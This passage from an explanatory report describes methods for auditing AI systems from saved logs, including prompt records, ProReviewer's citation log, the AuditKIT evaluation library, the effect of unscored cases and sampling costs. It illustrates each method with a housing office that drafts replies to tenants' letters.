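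The saved prompts also revealed a fault in the experiment itself. The researchers had meant to tell every product to decline if the documents did not contain the answer, but after the test they found from their logs that CustomGPT.ai's product had never received this instruction. It still declined 11.1% of all questions, compared with 3.3% for OpenAI's product and 0.2% for Gemini. Without the saved prompts, readers would have assumed that all three products had received the same instruction.

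This kind of diagnosis requires knowing the right answer, which the housing office rarely does when a letter arrives. It would have to use upheld complaints or test letters for which staff have identified the correct policies.

### Auditing many cases

An auditor can check a sample of outputs by following each statement back through the log to its source. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) tried this on a system that reviews scientific papers. As it reads, the system logs the paper's claims, open questions and notes, with the section each came from and any later revisions. The software rejects any strength or weakness in the final review that cites no log entry or cites one that doesn't exist.

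Two people audited 120 points from the reviews of 30 papers. The points cited 172 log entries, and the auditors checked two links:

| Check | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The cited entries support the point | 118 of 120 points | 98.3% |
| The entry matches the paper | 150 of 172 entries | 87.2% |
| The point passes both checks | 101 of 120 points | 84.2% |

An auditor who compared the reviews only with the log would have found problems in fewer than 2% of the points. Checking the log against the papers as well raised the share to about 16%. Some log entries contained a number from the wrong row or column of a table, often one with merged or layered headings. Others contained a correct result followed by an interpretation that was not in the paper. Errors were more common in entries that the system had revised repeatedly.

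With 120 points, the 84.2% has a margin of error of 6 or 7 percentage points, and somewhat more if errors cluster in particular papers. The audit also checked only what the reviews included, so it could not find omissions. In a separate test, Fang and colleagues used 115 papers that each contained one planted logical error. The reviews mentioned the error in 27% of the papers, compared with 21% for the best competing system. In some of the failures, the error appeared in the log but not in the review. An auditor should therefore also sample log entries that the output never cites. In the housing office, these would include passages that the search found but the draft did not use.

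ProReviewer's model uses its log to decide what to read next, so the log is more than a list of references added at the end. When Fang and colleagues replaced the log with free-form reasoning, the average quality score fell from 0.57 to 0.35. The log as a whole clearly affects the reviews, but this doesn't prove that a particular entry led to the point that cites it.

Reviewers can check only a limited number of cases by hand. *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) describes AuditKIT, a software library that automates some of this work. For retrieval systems, it measures how highly the relevant passages ranked, uses a language model to assess whether the answer is supported, and runs fixed checks on the evidence.

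AuditKIT leaves a case unscored if the log lacks the data for a check. Suppose the office audits 100 drafts, but the log is missing the passages for 40 of them. Of the other 60, 54 have full support, a pass rate of 90%. The rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 54%, if all 40 unscored drafts fail, to 94%, if they all pass. The auditor should therefore report the number of unscored drafts alongside the 90%.

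**Missed passages.** Average precision is a common measure of search quality. At each position where a relevant passage appears, it takes the share of results so far that are relevant, then adds these shares and divides by the number of relevant passages. Arora and colleagues found that software often counts only the relevant passages retrieved, which hides any that the search missed. If three policies apply to a letter and the search returns only one, in first place, this version gives a perfect 1.00, while dividing by all three gives 0.33. The auditor can calculate the lower score only if someone has already identified all three policies.

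AuditKIT has had limited validation. Its seven case studies, whose topics include retrieval, tool use and model comparisons, show that the choice of measure or software can change a result. Arora and colleagues do not present these studies as a ranking of models, and they state that their list of metrics counts implementations in the software, not independently validated measures. The office would need to compare the automatic verdicts with its staff's judgements on a sample of drafts before relying on them.

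Automatic checks can also break without anyone noticing. Before their main test, Do Rosario and colleagues ran their software on 107 difficult questions and found five defects. One was a silent failure in the component that recognised abstentions, which would have counted every abstention as a wrong answer. A later problem was easier to repair because they had saved the text sent to their automatic judges, three language models that voted on each answer. When one part of the test ran out of its daily allowance, 815 gradings were missing a vote. The researchers got the missing votes the next day without regenerating any answers, and 12 grades changed.

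Records of a model's internal workings could also help reviewers audit what it learned in training. Guo and colleagues trained one model on data that included toxic comments and another on data without them. A language model, Qwen3-14B, acted as the reviewer and had to tell which was which from the readable features that a sparse autoencoder found inside the model. Three features contained nearly all the useful information, but the reviewer's accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points with three features and 4 with five. Human reviewers might do better or worse.

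### Comparing costs

The records that are cheapest to keep are also useful for the widest range of tasks:

| Record | Extra cost | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, thresholds and versions | Almost no storage and no extra model runs | Explaining a label; finding a wrong setting |
| Passages, candidates and scores | A few kilobytes for identifiers and scores, plus the passage text | Checking a draft; separating search failures from the rest |
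| Full prompt and output | More storage, and private text to protect | Replay; finding missing instructions |
| Word scores | From one extra pass to thousands of runs per letter | Investigating a suspected clue in the classifier |
| Passage scores | About 32 runs per draft with ContextCite | Tracing a false statement to its source |

People's time often costs far more than computing. Do Rosario and colleagues collected and graded about 12,000 answers for less than $900 in fees to model suppliers, or under 8 cents each. In the contract study, participants took an average of 212 seconds per statement. At that rate, reviewing all 2,091 test cases would take 123 hours, while reviewing only the 237 that the classifier got wrong would take 14 hours.

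It is hard to know which 237 answers to review. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues trained or prompted three language models to pick out the wrong answers, and the best found only 30%. At that rate, reviewers would not see about 166 of them. Adding word highlights to the input made selection slightly worse, lowering the share of errors found from 17.5% to 15% for one model and from 10% to 5% for another.

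A random sample avoids this problem if the auditor only wants to know whether a fault is common. If 5% of the housing office's drafts contain a wrong promise, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Checking all 60 would take about three and a half hours at 212 seconds each. If the fault is in 1% of drafts, the same chance requires a sample of 299, which would take nearly 18 hours to check. An officer could shorten the search by using the retrieval log to find every draft whose prompt included Winter support 2.1, then starting with those that promise heaters to tenants under 65.
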